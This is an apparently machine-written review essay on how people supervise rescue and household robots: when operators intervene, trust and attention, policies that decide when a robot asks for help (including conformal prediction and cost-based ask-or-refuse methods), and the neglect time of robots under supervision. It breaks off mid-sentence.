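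The paper reports a 34% lower rate of emergency stops with an operator. But there were only five events, split three to two, which is as even as possible and what one would expect if the operator made no difference to safety. The events also differed in kind. In an autonomous mission, a robot fell, and the researchers counted it even though nobody had pressed the stop button. In a directed mission, someone pressed the button as a precaution when a robot started up a steep ramp. Safety observers walked behind the robots throughout, which nobody could do in a collapsed building, and one operator said he did not concentrate much on safety because he knew they were there.

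### Takeovers that made things worse

In a separate run in a cave, the operators lost confidence in the robots' navigation and took over. One of them recalled that by doing so, "we caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". He concluded that operators should trust the software more, because it had improved. This is a single incident, described without details of the terrain, so it doesn't show how often takeovers go wrong. Robinson and colleagues also cite Robin Murphy, who reports that operators contribute to more than half of all robot failures. But most rescue robots have been teleoperated, which gives their operators many more chances to make a mistake.

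In interviews after the Brisbane missions, experienced operators explained why they sometimes stepped in when they did not need to. One said he switched to the joystick out of "panic" and because he knew there were still objects to find. Another said trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before and that he wanted to intervene more often, though he thought the harder course might also be the reason. Operators also had good reason to step in, because a person with a good connection could drive faster than the software, which needed time to plan and slowed the robot when it strayed from its path.

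An operator who is driving one robot also has to neglect the others. One operator said he could do nothing else once he picked up the joystick. If two robots needed help at once, his rule was to start with whichever would need only ten seconds before it could carry on by itself.

Not stepping in can also cause problems. During one autonomous mission, an operator watched a four-legged robot walk into grass he would have steered it away from, and it fell. Overall, though, watching the robots without being allowed to intervene made both operators more willing to leave them alone. They found watching less stressful but more frustrating than directing the robots, and one suggested showing such missions to every new operator.

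### Novices and experienced supervisors

New operators are the most likely to step in too soon, according to Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot, running Team CSIRO Data61's software, explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI but were new to this simulator, and five were experienced. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so everyone saw the same events. In each tunnel the robot ran into trouble at a planned point, and the participant could give it a single waypoint at any time.

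Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants. They reacted to clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. The simulation ended as soon as a participant placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored. The area explored after novices intervened did not differ significantly from the area explored by a robot without help (p = 0.13, so a difference of that size could easily be chance), and some of the novices' waypoints reduced it. Robots helped by the intermediate and experienced groups explored more than those helped by novices or left alone.

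Intervening too early was probably only part of the problem. Most people placed the waypoint close to the robot, but the experienced ones also turned the robot away from the place where it had got into difficulty. In the first tunnel, both novices and intermediates directed it into a narrow passage. The intermediates shared some of the novices' mistakes but waited longer before intervening, so waiting longer may explain part of their advantage. Testing this would require varying the timing while keeping the waypoint the same.

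In the third tunnel, the robot did better without any of the participants. It made good progress until late in the mission, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, new one. Only a few participants noticed. Supervisors can easily see that a robot is stuck, but to notice that one is driving smoothly in a useless direction, they have to remember where it has been.

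Novices were also the most confident in their own interventions, with an average rating of 7.0 out of 10, against 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediates, though only 19 of the 27 answered. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their interventions help.

The experiment included only five experienced people. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Unlike an operator on a real mission, a novice who stepped in early could not correct the mistake with another waypoint.

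An older experiment with novices had more encouraging results. In *I call shotgun!* (Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues, 2004), more than 100 novices searched for objects with a real robot. Performance was better when the robot drove with the person's support than when the person drove with the robot's support. It was best when people concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions, which is close to the directed autonomy that the experts in Brisbane preferred.

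Most people who supervise a household robot will be novices. Unlike the participants in the tunnel study, they know the place well and can tell the robot which cupboard holds the plates. They are less likely to know whether a robot that has paused in front of it is stuck or still planning, which is the kind of judgement the novices in the tunnel study made badly.

### What the supervisor knows about the robot

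To judge whether a pause is a problem, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means knowing where the robot is, what state it is in and what will happen next. This takes a lot of effort to acquire from a distance. In *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues studied it during a 16-hour rescue drill with teleoperated robots. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They had difficulty fitting the robot's view into their picture of the site, and made up for this by talking to colleagues who were there.

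Poor awareness can also damage robots. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, reviewed twelve runs by the three best teams at a rescue competition in Padua, all with teleoperated robots. They found just over 50 incidents in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings, and traced every one to the operator's poor grasp of the robot's position, state or surroundings. Most of their other categories concerned communication among several people or robots and could not apply to one person with a joystick, so this result is less striking than it sounds. About half of the incidents involved obstacles. Some operators realised that a robot was caught on something only when the picture stopped changing or they heard its motors racing.

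More camera images did not necessarily help. One team had a camera that could see in all directions, yet that team had ten of the 15 incidents that involved manoeuvring in tight spaces. Another team's operator could turn a camera towards his robot's front wheels to see how close they were to an obstacle. That team had the fewest incidents in which an obstacle held the robot up, and got through some extremely narrow gaps.

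An exercise by KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency organisation, shows how hard the work remains with modern equipment. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes five days in Karlsruhe during which robotics researchers trained as operators. KHG's robots had no autonomous functions. In the main mission, the trainee had to drive a tracked robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room and open the door with a loop of steel wire on the robot's arm, while backing the robot up to make room for the door. Inside, the trainee had to take the lid off a shielded container, pick up an object the size of an AA battery from the floor, put it in the container, and then do everything in reverse order to get out.

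Three trainees did this in about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed instructions from a spotter standing near the robot to get it out safely. The trainees had video from the robot's own four cameras and from a second, smaller robot, which KHG always sends with its own operator to film the first from outside. As the trainees grew tired, they made many unnecessary movements.

Chiou and colleagues distinguish the effort of perceiving the scene from the effort of controlling the robot. Better cameras and maps reduce only the effort of perceiving, so the operator still has to move every joint of the arm. They therefore recommend adding autonomous functions that an operator can switch on when needed, such as driving through a safe area while the operator studies the map. Their evidence comes from informal notes and their own experience as trainees, but it fits what Burke and Scholtz observed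 almost 20 years earlier.

Autonomy frees the supervisor from the controls but can also remove clues that a robot has failed. Someone driving a robot notices at once when it stops responding. One of the Brisbane operators said he could not have known about a motor fault until he got round to that robot and saw that it had not moved. Robinson and colleagues think autonomy may have weakened their operators' situation awareness even as it improved the results. The owner of a home robot can see and hear it, but someone operating it remotely depends on its sensors, much as a rescuer does.

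### Who decides when control changes hands

If people step in too early and notice some problems too late, the robot's software could help decide when to switch control. In the earlier maze experiment, only the person could switch between the joystick and automatic navigation. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) added a program that could also switch. It continuously compared the robot's progress towards its goal with that of an ideal planner. If the shortfall grew too large, the program switched to the other mode, sounded an alarm and announced the new mode in a synthetic voice.

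Sixteen of the original 24 participants came back to the simulated maze seven months later. They finished in 374 seconds on average with mixed initiative, where both they and the program could switch, compared with 419 seconds with human initiative, where only they could. With mixed initiative, they were also faster at the distracting puzzles and found the work easier. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, so it acted mostly as a backup. But everyone had done the human-initiative run first, so practice alone might have made them faster.

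The researchers then used a real robot in a university building with twelve people and varied the order. The participants searched three places for hazard signs and for victims, represented by stuffed animals (a meerkat was alive, a teddy bear dead). This time human initiative took 328 seconds, mixed initiative 350 and pure teleoperation 366. Only the difference between human initiative and teleoperation was statistically significant.

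| | Simulated maze, 16 people | Real building, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person could switch | 419 s | 328 s |
| Person and program could switch | 374 s | 350 s |
| Switches per run, person only | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Switches per run, person and program | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| Of those, switches by the program | 1.3 | 3.4 |

In the building, the operator and the program sometimes kept overriding each other. For instance, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The program would detect that the robot was no longer heading for its goal and switch to automatic navigation, and the operator would switch back. Some participants found the program intrusive. Runs in which it switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the program may have switched more often when they were already struggling.

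Chiou and colleagues conclude that such a program needs to understand context. A robot makes no progress when its operator turns away to draw a map for the rescue team, or when the operator is carefully reversing it out of a corner. Taking control would help in the first case but might cause a collision in the second. Their program had a rule for reversing but did not account for the operator's curiosity. A home robot would face the same problem if its owner held its arm still to look at something in its hand, because it could not determine from lack of progress alone whether to wait or carry on.

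### Trusting the robot too much or too little

Whether to step in also depends on how much the supervisor trusts the robot. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants watched a simulated robot with an arm take objects from grocery shelves, a task much like tidying a kitchen. A successful attempt earned 3 points and a failed one lost 4. If the supervisor interrupted and did the job by joystick, the score was 0.

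If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it try is worth 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4 points on average. This is above zero when p is more than 4/7, or about 57%. A supervisor who wants the highest score should therefore let the robot try when p is above 4/7 and interrupt when it is below.

A supervisor can trust a robot too little or too much. If the robot has an 80% chance of success but the supervisor believes it is 50% and interrupts, this undertrust loses 1.6 points on average. If the real chance is 40% but the supervisor believes it is 70% and lets the robot try, this overtrust loses 1.2 points on average. The right threshold for interrupting also depends on how much damage a failure would do. If a failure would lose 27 points, because the robot might roll over and block the only passage, the supervisor should interrupt whenever the chance of success is below 90%. An early intervention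 is therefore not always a sign of too little trust.

In the experiment, most participants were more likely to interrupt the robot when they had little trust in it, especially if obstacles stood between its arm and the object. Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust partly from the interruptions, so their model builds in some of this link, but their estimates of trust corresponded to what participants reported in surveys.

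Undertrust has also affected real missions. At Fukushima, operators teleoperated robots that had autonomous functions, which Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin attribute to the nuclear industry's lack of trust in autonomy. People can lose trust in a robot even when it is doing the right thing. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player could not see. Half of the players were told "I'm busy", and the other half were given an explanation.

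Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game it had risen to 7.9 among players who had received the explanation, but only to 6.2 among the others. The explanation did not reduce the initial drop and took time to work. The players rated their trust but had few ways to act on it, since some fires required the robot's help. The experiment therefore does not show whether they would have overruled the robot.

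In the home, a mistake can undo the trust that a robot's friendly manner has built. A study discussed in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* found that older adults liked a robot with warm, sociable behaviour, but trusted it much less after it made an error with medication. This reaction may be sensible, but it becomes undertrust if they then refuse to let the robot do even low-risk tasks, such as carrying a cup.

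The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from people guided by a robot rather than supervising one. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette of the Georgia Tech Research Institute and colleagues let each participant see a robot do an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and filled the building with artificial smoke. Of 42 people, 37 followed the robot's faulty guidance, two waited beside it for instructions, and three left through the marked emergency exit, Robinette told R&D World (2016). People began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the evacuation, but some still followed it, according to CBS News. In simulations without an emergency, people were less inclined to trust a faulty robot.

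Later experiments, which varied the original design, support the same conclusion. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used a simulated evacuation in which the robot directed people away from the crowd. Participants were more likely to follow it when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (University of California, Merced, 2024) describes an experiment at the university in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions and then heard a robot's opinion. About two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them it might be wrong and its advice was in fact random.

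In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), the evacuation researchers acknowledge that they left many factors unexplored and that realistic emergencies are hard to stage. They have since been moving their experiments to virtual reality. Someone fleeing smoke also has less time and information than a trained supervisor with a map, so the figure of 37 out of 42 cannot be used to estimate how often supervisors go along with a robot's mistake.

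Explanations can make people trust a robot more whether or not they should, which is a problem for designers. In the firefighting game, an explanation restored trust that the robot deserved, but in the simulated evacuation, an empty explanation increased compliance. To judge a robot's reliability, a supervisor also needs to see how often it succeeds, as the Brisbane operators did by watching theirs work.

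### Lapses of attention

Supervisors with the right amount of trust can still miss a problem because they are looking elsewhere. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot while sorting objects into classes, and struggled to divide their attention between the two tasks. They judged whether the robot needed help mainly by whether it stopped, slowed down or retraced its path. The novices in the simulated tunnels relied on much the same signs, which appear only after the robot has started to lose time. Alerts from the robot are one way to get help sooner.

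Trust and attention affect each other. In the simulated maze with mixed initiative, one participant said that even if he completely neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". Neglecting the robot was reasonable there because the puzzles had priority and the program was working well. It would be riskier in a building where the program misread the situation.

Experts can lose focus too. A Brisbane operator reported some objects only near the end of a mission because he had been "distracted by robots doing cool things". Robinson and colleagues otherwise saw no sign that their operators became complacent, but the missions lasted only half an hour, and something was happening most of the time. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour.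 Watching a reliable household robot put away dishes all afternoon would be closer to Mackworth's test than to a rescue mission.

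## How a robot decides when to ask for help

A robot can partly make up for its supervisor's lapses of attention by sending a help request, a signal for a person to intervene. But requests interrupt people. A rescue supervisor who turns to one robot has to stop checking pictures of possible survivors from the others, and the owner of a home robot presumably bought it to avoid having to think about chores such as washing dishes.

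### Weighing help against interruption

A robot should ask for help when the expected gain from help, minus the harm of interrupting someone, is greater than what it would achieve alone. Suppose a search robot is moving slowly through debris and would explore 3 square metres in the next minute without help. With a good waypoint from a person, it would explore 15 square metres, but if the help does not work, it would explore none. Interrupting the supervisor does as much harm as losing 4 square metres of exploration.

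| Chance that help works | Expected gain from help | Gain minus interruption | Progress alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 5 | 3 | Ask |
| 40% | 6 | 2 | 3 | Carry on |

Asking for help and continuing alone are equally good when the chance that help will succeed is (3 + 4) ÷ 15, or about 47%. If the robot is completely stuck, its progress alone is zero and it should ask whenever the chance is above 27%. If the supervisor is dealing with an emergency elsewhere, raising the penalty for an interruption from 4 to 10, the slow robot should ask only if help is at least 87% likely to work. The right decision therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Novices' waypoints often achieved little in the simulated tunnels, so a robot with a novice supervisor should ask less often than one with an expert.

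Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the same reasoning to a robot arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They measure everything in retries. The right repair costs 1, and a wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start over. A question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

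- acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The term with 0.15 covers useless answers, which leave the robot to rely on its own diagnosis. Asking and acting have equal costs when p is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, since the cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. One that is right 80% of the time should act, since the cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the cost of a question is 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

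The robot may also have a source of information that is easier to consult than a person. Pathak and Krishna simulated an arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Software trained on data from the arm's force sensors identified the cause 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best software trained on camera images. A robot that has force sensors should check their data before it asks a person for help.

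### Fixed thresholds

The simplest method skips the calculation and sends an alert when the robot has clearly stopped making progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* uses two such rules as a baseline. One sends an alert if the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres in more than 12 seconds, and the other if the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. The second rule can catch a robot driving smoothly through a tunnel it has already explored, a problem that most participants in the earlier tunnel experiment missed.

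Fixed thresholds need no training data, and a supervisor can easily learn what each alert means. However, they account for only one part of the calculation, the robot's progress without help. The robot sends the same alert whether a waypoint would free it at once or it is wedged too tightly for any waypoint to help, and whether its supervisor is idle or busy. A threshold also cannot separate a stuck robot from one that has paused to plan, a distinction that novices in the tunnel experiment also failed to make. A longer time limit would reduce these false alarms but delay help when the robot needs it.

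### An alert policy trained on past interventions

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a neural network that chooses, at each moment, between sending an alert and carrying on. The researchers trained it on data from their own study of novice and experienced supervisors. The network receives a recent history of the robot's speed, changes in position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with small maps that show how difficult the surrounding ground is to cross. The history lets it detect gradual changes, such as a robot that is still moving but exploring less and less.

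During training, the network also learns to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would follow if a person stepped in. These predictions correspond to two of the quantities in the calculation above. The network separately estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher value. The two predictions do not trigger the alert directly, but learning them helps because all three outputs share the same internal representation of the situation.

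The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground in one time step | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new in one time step | −1 |
| Alert, a person intervenes, and the explored area grows | between 6 and 11 |
| Alert, a person intervenes, and there is no progress | −1 |
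| Alert, nobody intervenes, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Alert, nobody intervenes, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the increase in explored area. If the area is in square metres, a gain of 1 earns about 8.3, a gain of 5 earns 10.9 and a gain of 50 earns 11.0. The reward is therefore almost the same for a useful intervention as for an excellent one. It also includes no penalty for interrupting the supervisor when the help succeeds. Training therefore discourages useless alerts, but it does not teach the network to hold back a mildly useful one when the supervisor is busy.

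The researchers trained the network offline, using recordings, so it did not try out its own alerts on people. They cut 134 simulated runs into more than 99,000 short sequences and added artificial interventions modelled on those of the human participants. Offline training spares people thousands of badly timed alerts, but a network trained this way may overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the recordings, because there is little evidence to correct it. The researchers therefore used a training method that lowers such estimates.

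The first tests of the policy were in simulation, with helpers who responded immediately. When the helpers were modelled on novices, the robot explored 190 square metres with fixed thresholds and 217 with the learned policy. A much simpler rule, which sent an alert when the robot's predicted progress without help was below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help was above 0.2, reached 205. The two predictions alone thus accounted for more than half of the improvement, as they did with simulated experts.

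The researchers then ran an outdoor trial with 20 people, most of them novices, and a real four-legged Spot robot. Each person supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions, in random order, while also checking pictures of objects the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
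| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds. Participants also reported a significantly lower workload, but trust and recovery time did not differ significantly. The result is encouraging because the researchers had trained the policy entirely in simulated tunnels, and it still worked outdoors with real people.

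Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful, although one kind led to much better results. A company that chose between them by asking its users would probably miss the difference. More than a third of the learned policy's alerts still did not lead to both an intervention and progress. The trial measured success by the area explored, but in earlier simulations by Dimša and colleagues, the teams that mapped the building faster rescued fewer victims.

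### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A household robot may need help even when nothing is blocking it, because it does not know what its owner wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

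Their method, KnowNo, has a language model list several possible next steps and give a confidence to each. Language models often give high confidence to wrong answers, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed error rate. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect N calibration scenarios, for which they know the correct action.
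2. For each one, they calculate a score, κ = 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model gave the correct action little confidence.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the cutoff, q̂.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every action y that the model is at least 1 − q̂ confident in. The set of plausible actions is C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}.
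5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 calibration scenarios and an acceptable error rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.25. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks which bowl to use. If the owner says "the plastic bowl" and the model now gives it 0.95, only one action remains and the robot goes ahead.

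The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341 ÷ 401, or 85%. When that happens, the correct action is in the set. (Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly stricter, so that the guarantee is 99% likely to hold for the particular calibration scenarios they collected.)

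The argument holds even when the model is poor. A poor model often gives the correct action low confidence during calibration, which lowers the confidence an action needs to stay in the set of possible actions, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

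For a task with several steps, the method scores the whole sequence by the step at which the model was least confident in the correct action. In a test with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of tasks. Guaranteeing a success rate can therefore require a lot of human attention.

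### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action. It assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it and can carry out the action it chooses. In an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues' robot chose correctly in 87% of cases, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

The calibration scenarios must also resemble the ones the robot will face. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is harder to ensure in tasks with many steps. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studied software that predicts when a robot's policy will fail. The software's calibration could drift on unfamiliar skills, partly because the robot's failure rate on them differed from its rate on the skills used for calibration. A manufacturer could collect hundreds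 of scenarios in ordinary kitchens, but nobody has a representative sample of collapsed buildings.

KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) tries to address this limitation with questions that are easier to answer. Even a correct answer may not help if the robot misinterprets it. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, one model's accuracy after asking was 79% when the simulated person named the cause in the words of the model's answer options, but 54% when the person described what had happened instead ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers").

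Another limitation is that the error rate is an average, so a robot that is nearly always right about cups and nearly always wrong about metal bowls could still meet its target. KnowNo counts both kinds of mistake equally, although one leaves a cup in the wrong place and the other may start a fire.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, deals with this by giving each mistake its own cost, and lets the robot refuse as well as ask:

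| Robot's response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability that each column applies and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. If the only possibilities are that the instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot should carry it out when it is more than 83% likely to be clear. If the possibilities are clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 95%. The losses are value judgements, so a family with a toddler might reasonably set them differently from someone who lives alone.

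Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models from 2026, each with and without a reasoning step. Using the method, the models carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. They were also more cautious than models that simply chose between the three responses, asking for help with 29% of household instructions instead of 23% and carrying out 72% of the clear ones instead of 92%. Their average penalty was still much lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.83. Telling the models the penalties and leaving the decision to them gave an average of 0.57, so the explicit calculation was worth doing, although it required eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

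A rule modelled on KnowNo did worse than Derner's method on household instructions, with a cost of 0.40. But the two performed almost equally on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, which neither method had been calibrated for. Derner points out that a conformal guarantee no longer holds after such a change of setting. The rule may still work well there without the guarantee.

### Asking fewer questions, or for a different kind of help

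Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, tried to reduce the number of questions by changing the model itself. Before additional training, their small language model gave high confidence to wrong actions throughout the test. The cutoff therefore became so lenient that all six possible actions always stayed in the set, and the planner needed help at every step. Ordinary additional training reduced requests for help to 12.7% of steps. When the training also penalised sets that contained the correct action along with others, the figure fell to 9.7%, and the share of tasks completed without any help rose from 41% to 50%. The tasks were simple and took place in a simulated grid, such as picking up a ball and putting it next to a key.

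A home robot could also use what it knows about its owner. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that responds to a vague request by suggesting likely tasks, based on what the person has recently done and usually wants help with.

However, a person's answer does not always solve the robot's problem. A robot may have identified the right hole for a block and still be unable to insert it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends conformal prediction to cover such cases. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the request, and can also choose "none of the above". If one movement remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a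 person to take over and correct its movement.

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a person asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of the person's "dominant hand". If all ten movements the model is judging use the right-hand hole, it tends to approve them with high confidence, without accounting for the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might mean before it judges the movements.

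In a task of putting a cup in a bin, this robot needed human input for about 6% of the steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. These figures leave out the effort of watching, so they probably understate the advantage over having a person monitor every movement.

### Calling a remote operator after a physical failure

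*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of physical help on a household chore. Two robots, one with an arm and one carrying a box, had to collect six pieces of rubbish from several rooms within 25 minutes. OpenAI's o3, a language model from 2025, planned the work one action at a time. The software reported whether each action had succeeded, and after a failure the model could try again or call a remote operator.

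The operator then took control with a virtual-reality headset, solved the problem and reported in ordinary language what they had done, for example that the towel was now in the box. Without the report, the model would continue with an outdated plan and might send the robot to look for a towel that had already been moved.

Twelve people tried the system and also teleoperated the robots from start to finish. On average, the robots collected 1.6 pieces with help on demand and 2.7 under full teleoperation. Without help, the robots collected none in any of the twelve runs. They typically got stuck in a loop, such as searching repeatedly for an object the arm had dropped without the software detecting it.

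The difference between 1.6 and 2.7 was not statistically significant, but twelve people are too few to conclude that the two methods are equally good. Most of the gap came from objects that were hard to handle, such as crumpled paper and an empty bottle. Everyone also used full teleoperation first, so they had more practice by the time they helped on demand. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two methods.

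Help sometimes created new problems. In one case, the operator picked up crumpled paper that the robot's vision software had failed to detect and placed it in the box. The two robots then collided while the operator was returning the robot to its starting posture. Some participants typed instructions instead of taking control, but their instructions were not clear enough for the robot.

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that failed help gains nothing. If failed help instead does damage equivalent to 10 square metres of exploration, a 60% chance of success no longer justifies asking. Asking is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 1 square metre, less than the 3 square metres the robot would explore alone.

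Hasegawa and colleagues did not study in detail what happens when the software misjudges whether the robot has succeeded. The software may call an operator unnecessarily if it mistakes a success for a failure, and nothing prompts it to call one when it mistakes a failure for a success.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

All of these methods depend on some sign of trouble, and a robot that is confidently wrong may show none. With a fixed threshold, the robot asks for help only if it stops or returns to areas it has already covered. With the learned policy, it asks only in conditions where progress is likely to stall. KnowNo has it ask only when more than one action seems plausible, and Hasegawa and colleagues' planner has it ask only when the software detects a failure.

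Suppose the model in the bowl example gives 0.80 to the metal bowl and 0.15 to the plastic one. Only the metal bowl reaches the cutoff of 0.25, so the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows errors in up to 15% of cases. Conformal prediction limits the average rate of such errors, but it cannot identify which decisions are wrong.

A household robot that faced 20 such decisions a day with an error rate of 15% could make up to three mistakes a day. At 1%, it would make at most one every five days, but it would ask more questions. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, raising the target from 85% to 96% increased the share of steps that needed help from 1.0% to 13.3%.

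Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models on failures with known causes. One model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. In some cases, that answer was almost never chosen once it was moved from the end of the list to the beginning. The models also didn't take into account the penalty for asking a question. Several asked almost every time, even when the penalty was so high that asking was never worthwhile. These were fairly small models, and the strongest models of 2026 may judge their own certainty better.

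Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reliably expose its mistakes. Derner had each model classify every instruction ten times, and all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. His method did better by combining these classifications with separate ratings of how ambiguous, impossible or risky the instruction seemed, and by checking the combination against known answers.

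Pathak and Krishna recommend staging each type of failure before the robot enters service and measuring how often the robot diagnoses it correctly. If the robot is right about 32% of the time for dropped objects, it should ask about them whenever a question is less of a burden than about 5.3 retries, regardless of the model's confidence. These tests would catch a model that is often wrong, but they would miss the occasional mistakes of a usually reliable model and any types of failure that nobody thought to stage.

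A designer could also make the robot ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as heating a container or throwing away medicine, regardless of the model's confidence. The owner would have to answer some unnecessary questions, but the robot would ask about the metal bowl. Such a rule is harder to write for a search robot that is exploring the wrong wing of a building. The robot keeps moving and its map keeps growing, so neither the thresholds nor the learned policy is likely to trigger an alert. A supervisor who knows that the night shift was working in the other wing could still notice the mistake and redirect the robot.

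## How many robots one person can supervise

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot can go without attention and how much attention it needs each time. Even a robot that requests help at the right moment may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another.

### Neglect time and fan-out

A robot's neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably without human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define it with a curve that shows how a robot's performance declines after a person turns away. Neglect time ends when the curve falls below a minimum the designer chose. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot working properly again.

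A robot that alternates between the two takes up a fraction IT ÷ (IT + NT) of the supervisor's time, where IT is interaction time and NT is neglect time. The inverse of this fraction is the fan-out, the number of robots that would fill all of the supervisor's time:

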